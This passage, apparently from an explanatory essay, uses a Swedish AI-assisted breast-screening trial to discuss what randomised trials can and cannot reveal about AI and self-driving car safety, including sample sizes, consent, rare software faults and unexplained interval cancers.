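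A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because the two groups differ only by chance and by the method under test. It works well for breast screening partly because the outcome is fairly common. In the AI group, doctors diagnosed cancer in about eight of every 1,000 women, at screening or in the interval afterwards. Serious crashes are much rarer. If one driver in 1,000 hit a pedestrian each year, and a new braking system prevented a fifth of these collisions, a one-year trial would need about 350,000 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

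A manufacturer with millions of connected cars could run a trial of that size. For example, it could randomly assign cars a warning with or without a chime. The ethical obstacle is consent, because pedestrians can't opt out of meeting a car with the less effective warning, whereas women could decline to take part in the Swedish trial. A favourable average also would not show who bears the remaining risk, which matters for Koopman's view of acceptable safety.

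Trials can also miss rare failures. About 53,000 women were in the AI group. If a particular software fault had affected none of them, it could still affect up to one woman in about 17,700, by the same formula. In a national programme that screened a million women a year, it could affect as many as 56 of them each year. A software update could also introduce a fault that didn't exist during the trial.

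The trial's results don't explain the roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group. The software may have given some of those mammograms a low score, so that only one radiologist read them. In other cases, radiologists may have dismissed something the software had flagged, or the cancer may not yet have been visible. Investigators would have to review the individual images and records to find out, much as the NTSB did with Uber's logs. The cause matters because retraining the software could help only with the cancers it had failed to recognise.
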